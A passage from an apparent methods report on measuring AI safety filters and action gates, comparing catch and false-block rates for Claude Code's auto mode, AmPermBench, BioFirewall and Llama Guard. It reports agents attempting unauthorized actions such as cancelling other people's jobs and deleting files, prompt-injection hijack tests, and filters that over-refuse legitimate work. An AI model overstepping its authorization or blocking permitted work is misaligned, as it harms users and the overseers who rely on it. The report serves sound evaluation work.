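One of those design decisions shows why the benign calls were necessary. Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that read only the agent's tool calls, not the user's messages. It had the fewest misses of any version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

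Auto mode's J of about 0.83 therefore comes from comparing a small set of overreaches with ordinary traffic, most of which is nowhere near the boundary. It's a reasonable estimate for programmers who work like Anthropic's employees, but it doesn't measure how well the gate separates authorized deletions from unauthorized ones.

### AmPermBench: authorized and unauthorized targets side by side

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested that distinction. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for routine computer system maintenance. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel an old job for ticket 4812. The agent may cancel that job but must leave alone several others with similar names. A fixed rule determines which targets the agent may act on, based on the ticket, owner and part of the system that the user mentions.

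The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode on simulated systems, where it attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the list of permitted targets. A person who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with 44. The table gives the share of actions that auto mode blocked, with J in percentage points.

| Task | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | J |
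|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling jobs | 15 of 32 (46.9%) | 6 of 57 (10.5%) | +36.3 |
| Deleting code branches | 5 of 22 (22.7%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) | +2.7 |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 (25.0%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | −7.5 |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 (7.1%) | 1 of 4 (25.0%) | −17.9 |
| All tasks | 27 of 142 (19.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | −0.8 |

Overall, auto mode blocked safe and unsafe actions at almost the same rate, like a gate that blocked a fifth of all actions at random. But it clearly distinguished between them when the agent was canceling jobs, where the 36-point gap is hard to explain by chance. The negative J values are much weaker evidence. Only four of the file deletions were safe, and if the gate had allowed the one safe deletion it blocked, J for that task would have been +7.1.

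The pooled J also mixes different kinds of work. File deletions make up 59% of the unsafe actions, while job cancellations and service restarts make up 87% of the safe ones. The pooled J therefore mostly compares the catch rate on one task with the false-block rate on two others. A simple average of the four J values is +3.4 points, which is still very low.

The gate automatically allowed 93 of the agent's actions because they were outside the classifier's scope. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so the automatic approvals don't explain the poor result.

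The gate was stricter when the stakes were higher, but no better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones. On low-impact systems, such as a developer's own queue, it blocked 11.9% of unsafe actions and 9.2% of safe ones. On high-impact systems, which other people rely on, it blocked 25.3% of unsafe actions and 34.8% of safe ones.

Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic hides tool results from the classifier so an attacker can't use them to influence it. A list of jobs and their owners is one such result, and without it the classifier may be unable to determine whose job the agent is about to cancel. Ji and colleagues suspect the classifier relies partly on how many things a command affects.

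Repeated attempts also inflate the count of false blocks. When the gate blocked a legitimate command to restart several services, the agent often retried one service at a time, and each further block counted as a new error. The 13 false blocks on service restarts therefore probably reflect fewer than 13 separate misjudgments.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with the gate switched off. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks without the gate and 42 with it. The largest gain was in service restarts, from 14 tasks to 19. The researchers credit this gain to the gate blocking unauthorized restarts, but their table shows only one unsafe action blocked in that group, so most of the gain probably came from ordinary variation between runs. They ran each request only once with the gate and once without it.

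Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates with Anthropic's. Anthropic measured accidental overreach in ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench is a stress test that deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets close together. They take the difference as evidence that results depend on the workload, not that Anthropic's measurement was flawed, which seems right. An operator whose agents mostly edit code can expect rates closer to Anthropic's, while one whose agents clean up shared systems on vague instructions has more reason to worry about AmPermBench's. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, so these rates may no longer hold.

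### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which they had to approve the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Anthropic ran auto mode on the same commands.

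| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The dangerous command is a must-block control, and it works well here because it can reveal that testers are approving almost everything. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of permission prompts in normal use. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at that rate, their J was about 0.11 overall and 0.02 late in a long session.

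The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, since they had nothing of their own to lose. That could explain some of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but probably not most of it, because users doing normal work also approve almost everything.

The study is strong evidence that tired reviewers miss dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence that auto mode can tell dangerous commands from safe ones, because Anthropic reports no results for auto mode on commands it should allow. A filter that refused everything would have blocked all 1,053 commands and scored better than both the testers and auto mode.

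The other permission prompts already in each session, sometimes more than 50, could have served as must-allow controls, since most were presumably harmless. Running auto mode on those prompts would have given its false-block rate for the same sessions, and the testers' answers would have given a human false-block rate.

The 0.4% rate from March only partly fills this gap. If it still held, auto mode's J on the planted commands would be about 0.89, and auto mode certainly does not refuse everything. But that rate comes from Anthropic's employees and an earlier version of the classifier. Anthropic has since added rules about where data may go and extra checks before commands that could destroy unsaved work. Such changes can block legitimate actions as well as dangerous ones.

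Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier against the ones that succeeded. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some attacks secret, and auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, so the improvement wasn't just memorization. The same doubt applies here, though, because a classifier that had simply become stricter would also show this improvement, and Anthropic gives no false-block rate from before and after the change.

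Another test in the announcement shows why a comparison run with the filter off matters. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried to hijack three Claude models by planting text in the material they read, with 720 attempts per model. No attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but an average of just 0.09%, or about two of 2,160, succeeded with permission checks off. The filter had almost nothing to stop, so the perfect result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to these attacks.

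Anthropic's comparison of real sessions could have verification bias, because it covers only sessions that the company's safety systems flagged for review. A model graded these sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Suppose six sessions of each kind contained such harm, and the safety systems flagged all 12. If they flagged 95 manual sessions in total but 250 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented nothing. A random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode would show whether something like this happened.

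### Why "10% of sessions" shows little

The announcement also reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, and presents this as evidence that the gate is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. According to Vorwerck, the figure comes from a Gusto team's analysis of its own sessions since mid-May 2026.

A count of blocks can't show that a gate discriminates unless someone has checked which blocks were correct. Suppose that every action in every session was harmless and the gate blocked 0.4% of them. The share of sessions with at least one block would then be

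1 − 0.996ⁿ

where n is the number of actions the gate reviews in a session. With 26 actions, this is about 10%. False blocks alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure in sessions of quite ordinary length, and so could a gate that blocked one action in 250 at random.

The figure rules out a gate that refuses everything, which would have blocked something in nearly every session. It is equally compatible with a gate whose blocks were all correct. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the blocks he saw made sense, which is mildly encouraging, but he was judging only blocks. Gusto would have to label its blocks and a random sample of allowed actions to measure the false-block rate. It would also have to plant some dangerous commands to measure the catch rate.

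## How much evidence is enough, and what a report should contain

A filter that blocks none of its must-allow controls may still block some legitimate inputs in use. The rate of such blocking that the tester can rule out depends on how many controls they ran and how varied those controls were.

### What a clean result can show

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks a share q of legitimate inputs. The probability that it blocks none of n independent controls is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for q gives the usual 95% upper limit on the false-block rate:

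upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A filter with a false-block rate above this limit would produce a clean result less than one time in 20. Except in very small tests, the limit is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Controls, none of them blocked | Upper limit on the false-block rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
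| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

Two of these rows match control sets in *BioFirewall*, whose screening system refused none of five legitimate research plans and flagged none of 180 harmless sessions. The set of five is almost useless by itself, because a system that refused 45% of such plans would still accept all five one time in 20.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for detectors of AI-written text, which can mistakenly flag human writing. The formula holds only if the tester chooses n before seeing any results. A tester who keeps adding controls and stops when the result looks good needs a different method.

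When a filter makes some errors, a common choice is the *Wilson interval*. For k errors in n controls, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(k + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²) ± z ÷ (n + z²) × √(k(n − k) ÷ n + z²/4)

Anthropic reports that auto mode missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions, which corresponds to nine misses. The Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%, so auto mode's catch rate on such actions could be anywhere from 70% to 91%. The 0.4% false-block rate comes from 10,000 ordinary calls, and its interval is much narrower, from 0.29% to 0.54%. Testing another 50 overreaching actions would therefore improve the estimate of how well auto mode discriminates far more than testing another 10,000 ordinary calls.

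Papers calculate their limits in different ways, so the limits aren't directly comparable. For no errors in 100 controls, the one-sided formula above gives an upper limit of 2.95%, its two-sided version 3.6%, and the Wilson interval 3.7%. *BioFirewall* uses the one-sided limit. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) uses Wilson intervals because the simplest textbook interval shrinks to a single point when there are no errors. The differences are small, but a reader could mistake them for differences between filters if the papers didn't name their methods.

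### An interval for J

Youden's J combines two rates, so its interval has to allow for chance in both. If C is the catch rate on n₁ prohibited inputs and F is the false-block rate on n₂ legitimate ones, the approximate 95% interval is:

J ± 1.96 × √(C(1 − C) ÷ n₁ + F(1 − F) ÷ n₂)

In LatchBio's biology test, Llama Guard 4 caught 25 of 33 threats and blocked 22 of 40 routine tasks. Its J, the share of threats caught minus the share of routine tasks blocked, was therefore 0.21. The standard error is 0.108, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.42. Llama Guard 4 had the highest J in LatchBio's table, but it is barely distinguishable from a filter that ignores its input. With 100 tasks of each kind and the same rates, the interval would have been 0.08 to 0.34, which excludes zero but is still wide.

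This formula fails when a filter makes no errors, because the square root is then zero. Newcombe's method avoids the problem by building the interval for J from the two Wilson intervals. For Llama Guard 4 it gives −0.01 to 0.40, which leads to the same conclusion.

### When 810 tests are really 27

All of these formulas assume that the controls are independent. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) tested a filter that stops users of web applications from reaching other people's data. The best version blocked none of 810 legitimate requests, and Ndebugre reports an upper limit of 0.5% on the rate of wrongly blocked requests. But the 810 consisted of 27 requests sent 30 times each. Repeating a request shows whether a language model's verdict varies from run to run, but not how the filter would treat a new request. If we count only the 27 different requests, the upper limit is about 10.5%. Ndebugre acknowledges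 that the repeats measure consistency, not generalization, and used other applications to test generalization.

*BioFirewall* is an even more extreme case. Its system refused none of 288 legitimate gene-editing plans, which puts the upper limit on its refusal rate at 1.03%. But 280 of the plans came from one template in which only the gene's name changed, seven came from a second template, and one came from a third. If each template counts as one independent case, the upper limit is 63.2%. *BioFirewall* reports both limits and states that the number of independent cases is closer to three.

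Most test sets fall somewhere between these extremes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of controls = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, such as rewordings of one request, and ρ measures how similar a filter's results are within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, 250 prompts in 25 families of ten give about as much information as 132 independent prompts. If ρ is 1, they give only as much as 25. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering itself to calculate a formal interval.

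Attacks can also depend on one another. If an expert sends a hundred probes, adjusting each based on the last reply, Kaur counts all hundred as one trial. For a second trial, someone, preferably a different person, has to start again from the beginning.

The tester also has to decide what counts as one error. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested guards on agents' conversations with users. One guard blocked at least one action in 24.7% of the benign conversations. Some of those blocks were correct, because the agent had attempted something unauthorized, and the guard lifted others once the agent completed a missing step, such as asking for confirmation. In 101 of the benign conversations (8.1%), the guard blocked an authorized action and never let it through, and the task failed in 100 of them. The 8.1% is the better measure of lost work, while the 24.7% shows how often the guard intervened. The two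 figures differ by a factor of three, so a report that gives one without defining it could mislead readers.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

A tester who adjusts a filter's threshold after seeing the results can always reach zero false blocks, but the filter may then miss more of the actions it should block. *Influence Is Not Authority* reports this tradeoff for two versions of a guard that measures how strongly outside text influences an agent. At the thresholds that flagged none of the 96 benign actions, the guard missed 75% of unauthorized actions with one language model and 62.5% with another. The paper presents these figures as an after-the-fact analysis and doesn't recommend a threshold. If it had reported only "no false positives", readers would not have known about the misses.

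The remedy is to set the threshold on one sufficiently large group of inputs and test it on another. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested guards that screen instructions to robots, with each threshold set so that the guard flagged one of 71 benign instructions. On the harmful instructions that the guards found hardest to recognize, the robot completed the task without the guard flagging the instruction in 75% of runs with Llama Guard 3 and 58% with WildGuard. The intervals are 55% to 87% and 25% to 75%, respectively, and account for the choice of benign instructions, among other things. They are wide partly because each threshold depends on the one or two benign instructions that scored highest.

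The choice of blocking rule can also decide which filter looks better. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compares two versions of a guard that assigns each action a risk level. When the guard blocked only at level 4, attacks succeeded in 8.2% of episodes with the first version and 10.8% with the second. When it blocked from level 2 upward, the order reversed, though the gap was tiny (2.99% against 2.80%). The paper reports results under both rules and doesn't use them to pick one, which is right if nobody chose a rule beforehand.

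Readers need a way to check that a threshold was set before the results. *BioFirewall* stores its criteria in files marked as locked beforehand, but points out that this proves little because the mark is inside the file itself. A public registry that dates each entry would be stronger evidence. The criteria still had some effect, because the paper reports that three of its planned improvements missed their targets.

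### How much lost work is acceptable

Researchers often check whether a filter does harm by testing for a statistically significant drop in completed tasks. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a guard for coding agents that learns its rules from past misbehavior. On 100 tasks, the guard eliminated abnormal behavior in 41 and introduced it in three. Completion of benign tasks fell from 49% to 42%, and the interval for the change ran from a 17-point loss to a 3-point gain. The paper concludes that there is no evidence of a systematic reduction, since the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a 17-point loss, which would be about a third of the tasks the agent used to complete.

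A small test can easily miss a real loss. Drug regulators therefore require a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest acceptable loss, to be fixed before the trial. If an operator can accept a loss of five points, the whole confidence interval for the change has to lie above −5. *AgentGuard*'s result doesn't meet that standard, but it doesn't show that the guard failed either, because the true loss may be smaller than five points. If the two arms used different tasks, a tester would need nearly 800 in each just to narrow the interval to five points either side of the estimate. Running the same tasks in both arms usually reduces that number.

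The margin should apply to completed work, because some false blocks prevent more of it than others. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guard, 59.2% with one version of Llama Guard and 45.2% with one version of EMBGuard. If those differences held in a larger test, a five-point margin would rule out EMBGuard, while Llama Guard might pass.

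Zhang and colleagues set two limits in advance for *Deny Without Disabling*. First, they required the system to complete at least 90% of authorized uses. It completed 113 of 128, or 88.3%, which they reported as a miss. Without the preset limit, they could have described 88.3% as high. Second, they predicted that false claims of authority in the agents' material would change the system's actions by less than ten points in either direction, and the intervals stayed within that margin.

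### What each error costs

An operator can work out an acceptable false-block rate from three quantities: the share of inputs that are prohibited (π), the cost of a miss and the cost of a false block. A filter with catch rate C prevents harm worth π × C × (cost of a miss) per input. Its false blocks cost (1 − π) × F × (cost of a false block). The filter is worth having only if it prevents more than it costs, which means that

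F < C × π ÷ (1 − π) × (cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false block)

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones. If a miss does as much harm as 100 false blocks, the filter prevents more harm than it causes only if its false-block rate stays below 0.9%. If a miss does as much harm as ten false blocks, the limit is 0.09%.

The filter also has to be better than blocking everything. The table compares the three options for a filter with a 0.4% false-block rate, with losses expressed as the equivalent number of false blocks.

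| Cost of one miss | No filter | The filter | Block everything | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4,100 | 999,900 | No filter |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 14,000 | 999,900 | The filter |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,004,000 | 999,900 | Block everything |

A filter that ignores its input can never have a lower expected loss than both blocking everything and having no filter. If it blocks a random share b of inputs, its expected loss is b times the loss from blocking everything plus (1 − b) times the loss from having no filter. This is a weighted average, so it can't be lower than both. A filter with a J of zero therefore gives the operator no advantage over the better of those two options.

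The severity of each kind of mistake also determines how many attacks a tester should run. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. The regulator would approve the release only after 915 independent attacks produced no harmful results. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the regulator would need 9,204 such attacks.

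### When refusing a whole topic is right

The last row of the table supports a serious objection to everything so far: if one miss could help someone start a pandemic, a developer should refuse the whole topic and accept the complaints. For the filter in the table, blocking everything does less harm once a miss is worse than about 100,000 false blocks, and a pandemic would easily exceed that. Anthropic reasoned along these lines when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

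Blocking a whole topic, such as biology, can be a sound policy. But the developer should then claim that the filter "blocks biology", not that it "detects requests for biological weapons". An operator who believed the stronger claim might rely on the filter to catch a dangerous request that doesn't look like biology, such as a plain request to analyze an attached data file. The developer should also publish the false-block rate within the topic, even if it is close to 100%, so that researchers know how often the filter will block their legitimate requests.

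The calculation also depends on an honest estimate of the harm false blocks do. Some blocked users are working on vaccines or, like Hugging Face's security team, responding to an attack, which makes a false block more harmful. Others will take the same question to a model with no filter, so blocking them prevents less harm.

A deliberate ban still needs controls of both kinds, because people are bad at writing bans that cover what they intend. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) studied five public policies on who may do what with an organization's records. One author and three language models turned each policy's text into rules stating which requests a system must always refuse. The researchers then checked the rules against every possible request.

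Of the rules that faithfully copied an explicit restriction, 16 of the author's 23 and 63 of the models' 109 blocked something the policy allowed, usually because another rule in the policy granted the request. For instance, one section might say that only nurses may edit a chart, while another lets doctors edit it too. Used unchecked, the four sets of rules would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies grant. Another 12 rules from the models matched no request at all. They would pass every must-allow control, and only a must-block control would reveal that they do nothing.

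A topic ban needs must-allow controls from just outside the topic, to show where the ban ends, and must-block controls from inside it, to show that the ban works.

### A graded standard

No single test can support every claim a developer might make about a filter, so the standard below lists four claims and the evidence each one needs. The standard is this report's own proposal, and its numbers are judgments that others may want to change.

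| Grade | Claim | Minimum controls | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The filter is not a blanket refuser | 20 ordinary must-allow controls and 20 must-block controls | At least 15 correct verdicts on each |
| 2 | The filter is not a keyword or topic refuser | 60 matched pairs, ten in each of six topics, and 60 hard benign inputs that use words from the must-block controls | At least 45 correct verdicts on the harmful twins, the harmless twins and the hard benign inputs, and at least five of the ten harmless twins allowed in every topic |
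| 3 | The filter discriminates on its intended workload | 300 legitimate inputs sampled from that workload and 100 realistic prohibited ones | The upper limits on both error rates, and the interval for lost tasks, stay within bounds fixed in advance |
| 4 | The filter still does so in use | 20 must-allow and 20 must-block controls every day and after every change, with the Grade 3 test repeated each quarter | The operator explains every run with two or more false blocks, and the filter passes each Grade 3 test |

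Each grade also requires meeting all the grades above it in the table. The numbers are counts of independent controls that were not used to build or tune the filter. The tester runs each control with the filter on and off. For an action gate, a must-allow control passes only if the authorized action is completed, and "ask" counts as a block if nobody will be there to answer.

Grade 1 is deliberately easy for a working filter. A filter that blocks at random is most likely to pass when it blocks half of all inputs, and even then it passes only about once in 2,300 attempts. Grade 1 includes must-block controls because a filter that is switched off would otherwise pass. Yang's NeMo gate would almost certainly fail, since it let through only 1.6% of safe actions.

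Schwarz's monitors would pass Grade 1 on clear cases but fail Grade 2, because each allowed at most 22 of 70 harmless twins. A filter that only just meets Grade 2 has a J of 0.5 on the matched pairs, with an interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.65. That score is too low for most uses, but it rules out the possibility that the filter reacts only to the topic. The rule for individual topics prevents good results in five topics from hiding a refusal of the sixth. A developer who bans a topic on purpose should leave it out of this test and declare the ban beside the grade.

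For Grade 3, the operator sets the limits according to how much harm each of the two errors would do. With 300 legitimate inputs and no false blocks, the upper limit on the false-block rate is just under 1%. Keeping it under 1% takes 473 inputs if there is one false block and 628 if there are two. The 52 overreaches in Anthropic's March test would be too few for this grade.

Grade 4 exists because filters change even when nobody intends it. Shire and Kim found that a false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15% after an update to the underlying model. *BioFirewall* reports that a DeepSeek model caught none of the disguised toxins in one measurement and 78% of those it judged in a later one. Suppose a filter's false-block rate is 1% and the operator raises an alarm when the filter blocks two or more of 20 fresh controls. About 1.7% of runs will produce a false alarm. If the rate rises to 15%, the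 chance of an alarm is 82% in the next run and 97% within two runs.

Realistic test conditions also matter. Metere sent 10,000 legitimate messages of each of four kinds through a security system for agents. The part that reads the messages blocked none of them, but the full system blocked between 8,472 and 10,000 of each kind. It also caught every attack. One component flags more than 60 requests a minute as suspicious, and the test sent about 250 a second. Metere regards the blocking as correct under an abnormal load and expects the component not to block ordinary traffic. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a run at normal speed.

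### Grading BioFirewall

BioFirewall is a useful case to grade because its paper describes the control sets in unusual detail. The system reads a plan for editing the human genome and returns "allow", "flag for review" or "refuse". A flag holds the plan until a person approves it, unless the user has proved their identity. The table therefore gives both refusals and flags where the paper reports them.

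| Control set | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 605 harmless genes | 6.8% flagged | The selection left out genes that the system already associated with cancer |
| 120 genes that are sensitive to changes in dosage | All flagged, none refused | The paper counts a flag as the correct verdict |
| 5 legitimate research plans | None refused | The upper limit is 45% |
| 288 legitimate research plans | None refused | They came from three templates |
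| 180 harmless sessions of several steps | None flagged | One program generated them all |

The system clearly earns Grade 1. It allowed about 564 of the 605 harmless genes and flagged 80% of the genes in an independent list of cancer genes. The true false-flag rate is probably higher than 6.8%, because the harmless set excluded any gene that the system's own data linked to cancer. But no plausible correction would raise the rate enough to mean that the system refuses everything.

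The evidence isn't enough for Grade 2. The 180 harmless sessions are paired with attacks by category, but the pairs aren't closely matched. In one category, the attack makes 26 to 40 large deletions, while the harmless session makes two to four small insertions, so a filter that only counted steps could separate them. The closest thing to hard benign inputs is a set of four cases: three disclaimers and a harmless research chemical that resembles a listed toxin.

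The result of zero false alarms in 180 sessions also depended on luck. When new sessions were generated with 20 different random seeds, 12 of the seeds produced one false alarm among the 60 sessions in one category. That is a rate of about 1%, well below the upper bound of 4.9% given by zero false alarms in 60 sessions.

The system cannot reach Grade 3 yet because nobody has tested it on a sample of plans from working researchers. The result for the 288 plans covers only refusals, and the system may have sent many of them to human review, as it does with a plan to disable the cancer gene TP53 in the paper's own example. The paper claims no guarantee for real use and says that a general limit would require a separately assembled test, which Grade 3 also requires.

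### What a report should contain

STARD 2015, a checklist for medical researchers, lists 30 items that a report on a diagnostic test should include, and most of them apply to filters with little change.

| What a report on a filter should give | Counterpart in STARD 2015 |
|---|---|
| The written policy, and who labeled the inputs | The reference standard and the reason for choosing it |
| Where the controls came from, and how many are independent | How the researchers found and selected participants |
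| The mix of clear, borderline and hard benign inputs | The severity of disease in patients who have it, and the other conditions of those who don't |
| The threshold, and whether the tester fixed it in advance | The test's cut-off, and whether it was prespecified |
| The number of timeouts and unreadable verdicts | How the researchers handled indeterminate results |
| All four counts, for each kind of control | A table of test results against the reference standard |
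| Intervals for both rates, with the method named | Estimates of accuracy and their precision |
| Results with the filter off | None |

The last row has no counterpart because a diagnostic test only detects a disease, while a filter is supposed to prevent something. STARD helps readers judge a study but doesn't set a pass mark. The graded standard defines which claims a result can support, so a developer could use both.

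STARD-AI, an extension published in 2025, adds or modifies 18 items for diagnostic tests that use AI. They cover how researchers assembled their data, how the AI system works, and whether it treats some groups of people less fairly. For a filter, reporting on fairness means giving the false-block rate separately for each language and type of user. One overall rate isn't enough, because a filter can treat the same request very differently in two languages, as TS-Guard did with a hotel search in English and Turkish.

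The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) is more directly relevant. It sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they work, plan further assessment after release, and justify the conclusion that all this is sufficient. The plan for assessment after release corresponds to Grade 4. But the steps are about preventing misuse and don't require a false-block rate, so a system that refused everything could in principle satisfy them. A developer can fix this by including a maximum false-block rate in the first step's requirements.

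Kaur proposes a template for reporting tests in which no attack succeeded. Each report would give exact counts, the unit of counting, the degree of clustering and the evidence threshold. It would also state how often the same attacks succeed against a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behavior, which Kaur calls a positive control. Without that figure, a result of zero successes may mean only that the attacks were weak. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator.
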